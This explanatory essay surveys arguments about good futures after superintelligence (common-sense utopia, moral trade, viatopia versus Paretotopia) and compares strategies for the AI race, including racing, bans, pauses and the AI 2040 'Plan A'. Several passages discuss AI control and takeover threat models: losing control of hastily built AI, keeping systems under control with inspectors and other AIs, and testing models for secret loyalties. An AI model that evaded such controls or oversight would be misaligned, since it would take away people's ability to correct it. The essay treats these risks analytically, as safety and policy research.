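If common-sense utopia falls far short of the best feasible future, it might be worth risking for a chance at something better. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans. The safe plan has a 90 percent chance of producing common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a terrible dystopia. The table gives each plan's expected value under three moral views, counting a near-best future as 1.

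| Moral view | Common-sense utopia | Dystopia | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad both grow without limit | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Good and bad both have a limit | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Good has a limit but bad doesn't | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

Only the first view favours the ambitious plan. Treating all three views as equally likely and averaging their scores would put common-sense utopia at 0.53 and make the ambitious plan far worse than extinction. This method assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider that assumption arbitrary, and one alternative they find plausible gives the first view enough weight to make the ambitious plan much better.

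Even people who think there is a low limit to how good a future can be may be hard to satisfy. Suppose they count goods and bads separately, and consider happy lives around a single star more than half as good as any future could be. If misery counts equally, one star system full of it would keep a future from being mostly great, even if 10²² other systems were full of happy lives. One system in 10²² is the same proportion as about four millionths of a cent out of the world's $400 trillion of wealth.

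Moorhouse argued in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a future with only one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value would still contain real joy and freedom, which could far exceed everything good that humanity has achieved so far. He warned readers not to picture such a future as barren. He was taking questions during a week of discussion that Tremlett announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026).

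### Would people come to agree?

People can reach even a very specific outcome if they aim for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would similarly aim at the best futures, even with superintelligent advisers and plenty of time to think.

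People already agree on a lot, but mostly on things like health and wealth, which help with almost any aim. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying people's wishes both want to cure malaria. Once technology can redesign minds, the first might want minds that feel endless bliss and have hardly any wishes, which the second would consider nearly worthless. Pressure to conform may also explain some of today's agreement. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until 1890, when its president, under pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

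Past moral progress is also limited evidence. Many groups won their rights by protesting and going on strike. Chickens can't protest or strike, and developers could design digital workers that never complain.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad logic, but people may not want their basic values questioned. Politicians, for example, tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. Most people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead.

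Wealth may not make people much more altruistic either. The last section described a woman who would give away nearly all of a $1 billion fortune because more money for herself was worth so little. Real billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that income.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument holds whether or not moral truths exist independently of what people want. If such truths exist, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. Otherwise, people who start with different values have no reason to end up agreeing. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which of countless possible minds felt the most of it.

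But if there are no such truths, the complaint against common-sense utopia is also weaker. The future can then fall short only by somebody's standards, and a person who would be content with common-sense utopia even after long reflection isn't making a mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill could still predict that many people would want more if they thought about it longer, but that prediction wouldn't give anyone else the authority to overrule them.

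### Moral trade

People who never agree on moral questions can still bargain through moral trade, an exchange in which each party gets more of what they value. For example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering, both think the world has improved.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to space. In their example, most people want something like a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The majority keeps the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies.

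Suppose the utilitarians are 1 percent of humanity and everyone starts with an equal claim to the 20 billion galaxies. Without trade, they control 200 million galaxies and achieve about 1 percent of what they want. If they trade their share of the Milky Way, and perhaps some of their present wealth, for all the other galaxies, they achieve more than 99.99 percent of what they want, and the majority loses nothing it cares about.

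Two groups can also share the same resources. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If each group considered this 90 percent as good as its own ideal, both would prefer it to taking half the galaxies each. A minority that cared about digital minds could also pay everyone else to treat them well, if good treatment was cheap.

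#### When there is nothing to trade

These bargains work because one side is easy to satisfy or because both can benefit from the same resources. They fail when two groups have linear preferences for different things. Suppose one group wants to fill galaxies with blissful minds, the other wants to fill them with temples, and each controls half the galaxies. If the minds and temples can't share a galaxy, every galaxy one group gains is a loss to the other, so no trade can give both groups more than 50 percent of what they want.

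Groups with similar values can have especially little to trade. Two people who care most about worship, but worship different gods, may each find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist than with each other.

The utilitarians in the galaxy example would probably have rivals of this kind. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 1,000 has suitably altruistic aims, they might make up one in 100 of those with linear preferences. If everyone in that larger group held equal resources and had nothing useful to trade, the altruists would get about 1 percent of the distant galaxies. Overall, if humanity survives, MacAskill expects the future to achieve 5 to 10 percent of its potential value, a higher estimate than the less than 1 percent given in an earlier book.

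The timing of a bargain also matters. Someone with an ordinary income might trade a claim to a distant galaxy for a house and a secure retirement. Once abundance has provided both, the only thing they still want may be more galaxies. People who hope for moral trade therefore have a reason to start bargaining before everyone is rich.

Bargaining could also fail for political reasons. If a few people hold all the power, perhaps none of them will have the values that would lead to the best future. Or a majority could ban something it mildly dislikes but a minority treasures.

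#### Threats

Bargaining gives people a reason to threaten what others care about. Suppose Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice is indifferent to it. Alice threatens to torment millions of animals unless Bob gives her part of his wealth. If he pays, she spends the money on things he considers worthless. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat so that people believe her next time. Either way, Bob will probably wish he had never dealt with her.

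A small number of threats could destroy more value than trade creates. Suppose trade would raise the value of the future from 50 to 90, on a scale where using all resources perfectly is worth 100. Suppose also that people use 1 percent of resources to carry out threats, and that resources used for harm do 50 times as much bad as they could have done good. The threats would then remove 50 points, leaving about 40, so everyone's future would have been better without any bargaining.

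People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they haven't studied the subject closely. Researchers publish little about it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. If someone found a way to prevent threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill would expect trade to produce mostly great futures, except by the standards of linear views.

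### The case against aiming higher

The philosopher Gerald Gaus thought that pursuing an ideal society can be a mistake even for people who want justice. Gaus (2018) restates an argument from his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* using an imaginary society in which officials decide on public goods, such as roads, and markets handle private goods, incomes and jobs. In its reformers' ideal, people would vote on everything except private goods. The reformers score the present at 50 for justice and their ideal at 100.

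They could begin by letting people vote on public goods. This would bring society closer to the ideal, but incomes would still be unequal, so the rich might control the vote and justice could fall to 40. Letting officials set incomes would take society further from the ideal but raise justice to 60. Gaus calls this "The Choice", a decision between a fairly reliable improvement and a step towards the ideal.

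If the first reform would leave society at either 100 or 40, it is better than the second only if the chance of reaching 100 is more than one in three. Gaus doubts that anyone can estimate such a chance. Even in this simple example, there are 81 ways to organise society, and people have reliable knowledge only of those that resemble their own. They will probably also change their minds about the ideal as they approach it.

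In *How political idealism leads us astray* (Niskanen Center, 2016), Will Wilkinson draws on Gaus's book to warn against political idealism. Revolutionary communists opposed gradual reforms because they feared workers would settle for a better but still unjust system. Tens of millions of people starved, disappeared or were killed by the revolutionaries, who never created the society they had promised. Wilkinson once believed in a society without a state, and he says he maintained this belief by exaggerating every scrap of evidence for it.

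#### The temptation to seize power

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against trying to override other people's values, even for someone who believes that almost everyone else's values would waste the universe. They imagine a person with a billionth of the world's power who increases it a hundredfold. By that person's own standards, this might add only a millionth of the best possible value to the future. The same person could do more by helping humanity survive and think well, if people's values would converge under good conditions.

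That argument should discourage most people from seeking power, but it is weakest for those most able to seize it, such as the head of an AI company or a superpower, who starts with far more than a billionth of the world's power. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention other arguments against seeking power.

#### Learning from people who are wrong

Gaus wants people to live under shared rules that nearly everyone can accept, even though hardly anyone thinks they are the best. He argues that this helps people discover what justice is. An atheist and an evangelical Christian may refuse to listen to each other, but ideas can still pass between them if the Christian talks with a Catholic scientist, who talks with a secular scientist, who talks with the atheist. If each group withdraws into its own community, it can live by its values but loses contact with people who might correct them.

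His argument shows a drawback of the galaxy bargain. If the utilitarians leave for distant galaxies and everyone else stays home, both groups get what they currently want. But the utilitarians may have misunderstood happiness, and with nobody nearby to disagree, they could repeat the mistake for billions of years.

#### Improving the ship

A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* made a similar case for gradual progress. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a near-best future to a small island that a ship is trying to find. The reader would rather improve the ship so that it reliably reaches better parts of the sea, since Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think it will probably miss the island. Moorhouse replied that people don't have to choose whatever makes a great future most likely, and that some ways of pursuing one, including an extreme concentration of power, could well do more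 harm than good. He hopes that aiming for a great future and improving on the likely one will usually involve similar actions.

Gradual improvement can fail too, because it may refine the wrong approach. Gaus compares it to a company that keeps making better Betamax recorders when it should be working on a different technology. The company can switch later, but humanity may be unable to reverse a decision about who owns the galaxies. Shared standards are also least reliable for victims who can't object. Wilkinson writes that nobody needs a theory of justice to know that a boot on their neck is unjust, but a digital mind that developers had trained never to complain would not report its mistreatment.

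### Viatopia

In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, a stage that society passes through on its way to a near-best future. The name means "by way of this place". Society can aim for viatopia without yet knowing what that near-best future will look like. He compares viatopia to high ground, which travellers lost in the wilderness should climb to see the land before choosing a route.

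In a viatopia, people would have abundant resources and advanced technology, face very little risk of catastrophe, and be able to trade with one another and avoid war. They would also keep many futures possible, reflect on their values and debate in ways that let better arguments win. One version is the "long reflection", a safe period in which humanity works out what to do next. MacAskill doesn't think it has to last long, since superintelligence could do a lot of thinking in a short time.

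On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, Rob Wiblin asked whether the idea was trivial. Saying that people should get to a position from which they can reach a good future doesn't tell them how to get there. MacAskill conceded that it isn't "the most substantive thing" and described it as a framework for organising people's thinking. The idea does rule out both imposing a finished utopia and dealing with problems one at a time without a wider aim.

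Another difficulty is that the precise definition of a viatopia allows a high risk of extinction. A society counts as a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50 percent of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 40 percent chance of extinction would therefore qualify if it was otherwise certain to reach the best feasible outcome. MacAskill's list of conditions would exclude this society because the list includes very low catastrophic risk.

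MacAskill credits Drexler with one of the few attempts to describe a good world after superintelligence. Their two aims differ on most points.

| | Paretotopia | Viatopia |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A future worth living in | A stage on the way to a better future |
| Standard of comparison | Life today | The best feasible future |
| Who has to benefit | Almost everyone | Nobody in particular |
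| Unborn people, animals and digital minds | Matter if today's actors care about them | Matter as much as the best moral view implies |
| How to recognise it | Ask people what they prefer | Forecast the long-term future and judge its value |
| Main practical use | Gives rivals a reason to cooperate | Helps people decide which problems come first |
| Main weakness | Can include a popular moral mistake | Can ask living people for large sacrifices |

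A world can be a Paretotopia without being a viatopia, and vice versa. In the last section's example, the first AI companies divided the galaxies among themselves, and the long-term future was worth 30 out of 100. That world could be a Paretotopia, because everyone now alive might be rich and healthy, but it couldn't be a viatopia. A generation that kept its incomes flat for 50 years while it made AI safe might be living in a viatopia, but few of its members would strongly prefer their lives to ours.

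The two aims conflict most over permanent promises. Rivals who fear one another want guaranteed shares of the new wealth, whereas MacAskill wants to keep options open. A treaty could partly serve both aims by permanently guaranteeing every country's territory, security and income but leaving the distant galaxies unclaimed until people know more. Most living people would lose almost nothing, since they have no use for another galaxy, but anyone who wants one would have to wait.

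A reader commenting on MacAskill's essay objects to his use of "we", arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to have the discussion he wants, and that even the enlightened can't agree. Drexler's argument may help, since it doesn't require people to agree about values. Governments that would never join a search for moral truth might still sign a treaty that made them rich and, as a side effect, left time for the search.

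## Choosing between speed, delay and cooperation

A government that wants a Paretotopia, or only wants to avoid a catastrophe, still has to decide what to do about AI next year. It could race for a decisive lead, join a worldwide ban, or plan a short pause. It could also postpone irreversible decisions, or prepare an agreement for rivals to adopt later. Each strategy could do great harm if the beliefs behind it are wrong.

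### Racing for a decisive lead

The argument for racing is that somebody will build superintelligence soon and use it to dominate everyone else, so a decent country should build it before a tyrannical one does. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to change what makes a country militarily powerful and worries about the security of democracies. Racing would mean building data centres as fast as possible, denying chips to rivals, protecting models from theft and removing rules that slow developers.

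*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither competed. A country that pauses becomes weaker relative to its rival immediately, whereas the danger from misaligned AI comes later. Each side therefore puts as little effort into alignment as it can.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish country. Grace compares the competitors to chess champions who play fiercely at an event that only gives prizes for checkers. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a country gains by speeding up while its rival holds back, and a country gains nothing if the AI it builds kills its own people too.

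Someone who favours racing has to believe that their country will win, that it can control what it builds in a hurry, that no rival will attack first and that its leaders won't abuse their victory. Suppose a government is 70 percent sure of winning and thinks any winner has an 80 percent chance of keeping control. Its chance of the victory it wants is then 56 percent. In Drexler's game, victory was worth 100 and defeat −100. If losing control also counts as −100, racing is worth

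0.56 × 100 + 0.44 × (−100) = 12.

Cooperation is worth 95 if both sides honour it. If a rival that cheated would be certain to win, cooperating is better than racing only when the rival is more than 57 percent likely to keep its word. A government that distrusts its rival may therefore race even though it expects a 44 percent chance of disaster.

Racing might prevent a permanent tyranny if AI is easy to steer and a rival would otherwise impose one, but it could kill everyone if AI is hard to steer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the danger.

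### Can anyone be confident of winning?

Drexler argues that nobody can be sure of winning a race to superintelligence. New algorithms can reduce the need for chips, so a lead in chips may not last. A country also doesn't know what its rival has discovered or stolen. Chinese hackers had access to American infrastructure for years before their operation, Volt Typhoon, was discovered in 2023. Even a real technical lead might not bring victory, because new weapons, from tanks to small drones, have often performed unexpectedly in war.

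Racing is a gamble, but a government may still race if it thinks the alternative is certain defeat. Drexler also accepts that one side's advantage might eventually become obvious.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how uncertainty affects a race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety is *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

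Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It has no reason to do so as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*),

so the highest safety level the leader can afford is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can afford a level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 percent.

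The table shows the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 22% |

An enmity of 0.1 means a team would get 90 percent as much from a rival's success as from its own. The model therefore supports Drexler's hope that a shared future would make rivals less reckless, provided they believe the winner will share. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study companies that promise in advance to share their profits.

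The model only partly supports his point about uncertainty. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, both choose a safety level of 0.5. The risk is then 50 percent instead of 67 percent, so uncertainty makes them more careful but doesn't stop them from racing.

That finding, that telling rivals who is ahead increases the risk, concerns teams with no agreement to enforce, so it isn't necessarily an argument against inspections that would enforce one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Inspectors would therefore do best to report whether a rival is keeping an agreement and reveal as little as possible about how capable its systems are.

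A high risk of disaster may not stop a race either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game between two developers. If both are careful, each earns 59. A reckless developer earns 121.6 against a careful rival and 68 against a reckless one, but nothing if a disaster happens. A careful developer facing a reckless rival earns 5.4. A developer with a careful rival therefore does better by being careful if the risk of disaster is above 51.5 percent, but with a reckless rival the risk must be above 92.1 percent.

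In this game, a disaster hurts only the developer that cut corners. If one reckless developer could kill everyone, its rival might see no point in being careful, however high or low the risk. Both would then need to agree to stop together.

### A worldwide ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want such an agreement to have no end date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty that would forbid people to develop superintelligence until they can do so safely. The treaty would limit the computing power used in training, track chips and prohibit dangerous research.

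A ban makes sense for someone who thinks that alignment is very hard, that a reckless project anywhere could kill everyone, and that governments can find such projects. The draft's supporters concede that the United States would lose its lead in AI, that inspections might expose secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but they consider a race more dangerous than any of this.

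If AI is easier to steer than supporters of a ban think, people could die waiting for medicine that superintelligence would have provided. If governments can't enforce the ban, the most secretive or least cooperative countries could continue development alone. Bostrom adds that even a successful ban could become permanent by accident, because a tightly enforced worldwide treaty leaves no place where development continues. He also fears that the system needed to enforce the ban could eventually turn totalitarian.

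### Moving fast and pausing late

Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it, or being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This depends on safety research advancing rapidly once researchers have AGI to study. He describes three ways to pause.

The leading developer could use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom thinks the leader is only a few months ahead. In his typical scenario for safety work after AGI, using a three-month lead this way would reduce a 50 percent risk to 37 percent, and using a six-month lead would reduce it to 33 percent. The 1.3-year pause that is optimal in his model would reduce it to 26 percent. Even a short pause would achieve much of the benefit if safety work progressed as quickly as he assumes.

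In the second, a government orders a moratorium. This can last longer but brings more bureaucracy and a greater risk that the military takes over. In the third, countries agree on a prohibition. Bostrom is more hopeful about a limited version, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors might only have to check that the biggest data centres were idle, which is much easier than working out what a running data centre is being used for.

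Bostrom lists many ways for a pause to backfire:

- **Bad timing.** If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If warnings go unheeded and nothing terrible happens, people may ignore later ones.
- **Bad rules.** Companies may spend their time on paperwork that does nothing about the real dangers.
- **Displacement.** Developers may go underground or move to less careful countries. An exemption for national security would shift the work to the military, where the public can see less of it.
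- **Conflict.** Governments may cheat or accuse each other of cheating. A recession could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. Some campaigners may become violent, and AI companies may join forces to play down the risks.
- **A sudden jump afterwards.** If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may leap ahead when it ends.
- **Longer exposure to other dangers.** More advanced AI might have reduced the threat from existing AI systems, or from a war or a pandemic.
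- **No end.** Governments may keep extending a pause that they had presented as brief.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that continued through a three-year ban on large training runs, the first run after the ban would achieve as much as a run 216 times its size would have before it. The ban would also slow algorithmic research, so the gain would probably be smaller.

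Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI also conflicts with his advice to pause once it is reached. If every developer hurries, none is likely to have much of a lead left for a pause. And if the burst of safety progress doesn't come, hurrying will only have brought the most dangerous moment closer.

### Postponing what nobody can reverse

Forethought wants people to postpone specific decisions, whether or not they delay AI as a whole. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Postponing the most important ones makes sense for anyone who thinks lock-in is likely and people will understand the questions better later.

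Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that countries agree now to restrict claims on resources in space, but that the restrictions take effect only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Governments that doubt this will ever happen would expect to lose nothing by signing.

Forethought also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them, just as Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started to negotiate permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later.

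Expiry dates on agreements may protect people less well when AI advances quickly, because one country could become unbeatable before an agreement expires and then dictate the next one. If renewal fails and a ban on claiming star systems lapses, the strongest country can start claiming them, so such a ban should stay in force until the parties agree to replace it.

Forethought also favors slowing the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Most leaders would probably welcome this, since an economy that doubles every six months would threaten anyone now in power. A country that cheated could gain a lot from a few weeks of secret software development, but power stations and chip factories take time to build and are hard to hide. The United States could limit how many it builds each year and keep the limit only if China does the same. Each side could see and respond to what the other did, so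 both would have a reason to keep cooperating.

A more ambitious suggestion is that China might let the United States lead in developing superintelligence in return for a guaranteed share of the wealth and power. Forethought calls this a hard ask, but argues that 80 percent of a very large total is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it. This argument depends on diminishing returns. In the earlier thousandfold example, a country with logarithmic utility would value the guaranteed share at 7.38 and the gamble at 6.08. A country with linear preferences would value them almost equally.

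Postponing decisions wastes some time if AI is easy to steer and people already understand the questions well, and it won't make AI safe if AI is hard to steer. Forethought expects many of its suggestions to prove mistaken or even harmful.

### Preparing for a late change of course

Drexler's late pivot depends on people preparing the alternative while their governments are still competing. His plan has four steps:

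1. **Find something that serious people will discuss.** To bridge the gap between realistic technologies and credible ones, he suggested starting with familiar ideas, such as widespread automation instead of superintelligence, or better defences instead of perfect ones.
2. **Hold unofficial talks.** Diplomats call these "track two", as opposed to the official "track one". Participants can explore agreements without committing their governments.
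3. **Write draft agreements and contingency plans.** Analysts inside each government can do this without their leaders' approval. Leaders might regard the work as preparation for something unlikely.
4. **Change course when events discredit the old policy.** Leaders who suddenly need an alternative would find one that people in rival governments already understand.

If one government sees the need to cooperate before the other, it could apply what Drexler calls "coercive cooperation", pressure on a rival to accept something that benefits both. Drexler follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in distinguishing threats, which promise punishment, from warnings, which point out a danger that the situation creates anyway, and he prefers warnings. A government could warn, for example, that an arms race risks destroying both countries. Drexler adds that a rival that understands the offer and still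 refuses may have hostile intentions. But it may also just distrust the inspectors, so treating refusal as hostility could restart the arms race.

The plan requires steerable AI, a shock that comes before one side has won, and leaders willing to use the drafts. If Drexler is wrong, preparing the drafts will have wasted little effort. The greater danger is that governments treat a planned change of course as permission to keep racing until it is too late. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Cotton-Barratt calls the approach "strategic judo", because Drexler wants to arrange matters so that powerful people choose good outcomes for their own reasons. He also asks which concrete actions would bring such a world closer.

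### What happened in 2026

Heads of government have begun to discuss a subject that Drexler once thought no serious policymaker could mention. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*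 (Voice of America, November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

These talks support the first part of Drexler's plan, because superintelligence is now a subject of official diplomacy. But neither government has announced limits on training, inspections of data centres or a division of the gains. A channel for incidents could help prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, even if the two countries never agree on anything else.

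### A plan with dates and inspectors

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team at the AI Futures Project, contains a much more detailed plan. Under this "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The Plan A team thinks the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that the inspection equipment would take one or two years to develop. China might agree because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

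Both countries then raise a limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to study alignment for several years. Inspectors, secure data centres and other AIs keep the systems under control, so researchers don't have to trust them completely. Meanwhile the economy grows enormously, and a payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

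The plan avoids a longer delay because agreements break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last US-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons expired in 2026. The 1.5 percent of chips that remain hidden could also support a secret project, which the team expects would take more than a decade to become dangerous.

Faster algorithms could shorten that decade. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, then after a little over two years the hidden chips could do the work that all existing chips do now. Kokotajlo's estimate therefore holds only if a secret project improves its algorithms much more slowly than the whole industry does today. That is plausible for a small group without access to other people's research, but less so if its AI systems can do the research.

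In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, added to this worry by writing that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent progress, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A treaty that limited only training runs above that size would not have covered them. This favours Plan A's ceiling on model capabilities over a simple limit on computing power, though the ceiling would require measuring capabilities reliably. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so tracking chips remains useful.

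Plan A has political weaknesses too. One commenter on the announcement thinks that a government frightened enough to make this deal would instead take over its AI companies. Other countries would receive a share of the wealth but have little influence. Around 2040, the two governments would give trustworthy AI the final say over nuclear weapons and attempted coups, which is the kind of permanent decision Forethought wants to postpone.

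### Comparing the strategies

The table compares the strategies under three conditions. In the last, people can steer AI, but only a few of them control it.

| Strategy | AI is easy to steer | AI is hard to steer | AI is steerable but power is concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for a lead | Early benefits, with a risk of war | The most dangerous choice | The winner can rule everyone |
| Worldwide ban | Many people die waiting | The safest choice if it holds | Prevents rule by AI's owners, but gives enforcers power |
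| Move fast, then pause | Early benefits after a short delay | Works only if safety work speeds up | A few people decide when the pause ends |
| Postpone irreversible decisions | Costs some time | Buys time but doesn't make AI safe | Protects outsiders if someone can enforce it |
| Prepare a late agreement | Makes peace and sharing more likely | Allows a joint pause if leaders act in time | Works only if rivals sign before one is far ahead |
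| Plan A | Delays superintelligence by ten years | Gives safety researchers those ten years | Two governments restrain each other, but others depend on them |

No strategy does well under all three conditions. A government that doesn't know which one it faces can still take several steps that help in each.

Protecting advanced models from theft, including theft by the people who run the company, is useful in several scenarios. If AI is easy to steer, protection keeps the models away from terrorists. If AI is hard to steer, protection stops a less careful group from stealing and deploying a dangerous model, and makes a developer's lead last long enough for a pause. If the problem is that AI could help a few people seize power, limits on executives' access make a coup harder. Forethought also recommends testing models for secret loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups and buying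 military AI from several suppliers.

Governments can also develop better ways to inspect chips and measure AI capabilities. If AI is steerable, rivals could use inspections to enforce a division of the gains. If it is hard to steer, inspections would make a joint pause possible, and better measurements would show when to begin it. Where a few people hold power, outside inspectors could discover a secret project in time to stop it.

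Drafting agreements now takes even less effort. A draft could cover emergency pauses, guaranteed shares of new wealth and limits on claims in space, with each part usable on its own. The part on shares should come first, while neither rival knows who will win.

Each of these steps has drawbacks. Tight security can hide abuses as well as prevent theft, and a government could use inspection equipment to watch its own citizens. Outside auditors would need access to the most secure projects, and the agreements would have to specify what inspectors may see and who receives their reports.
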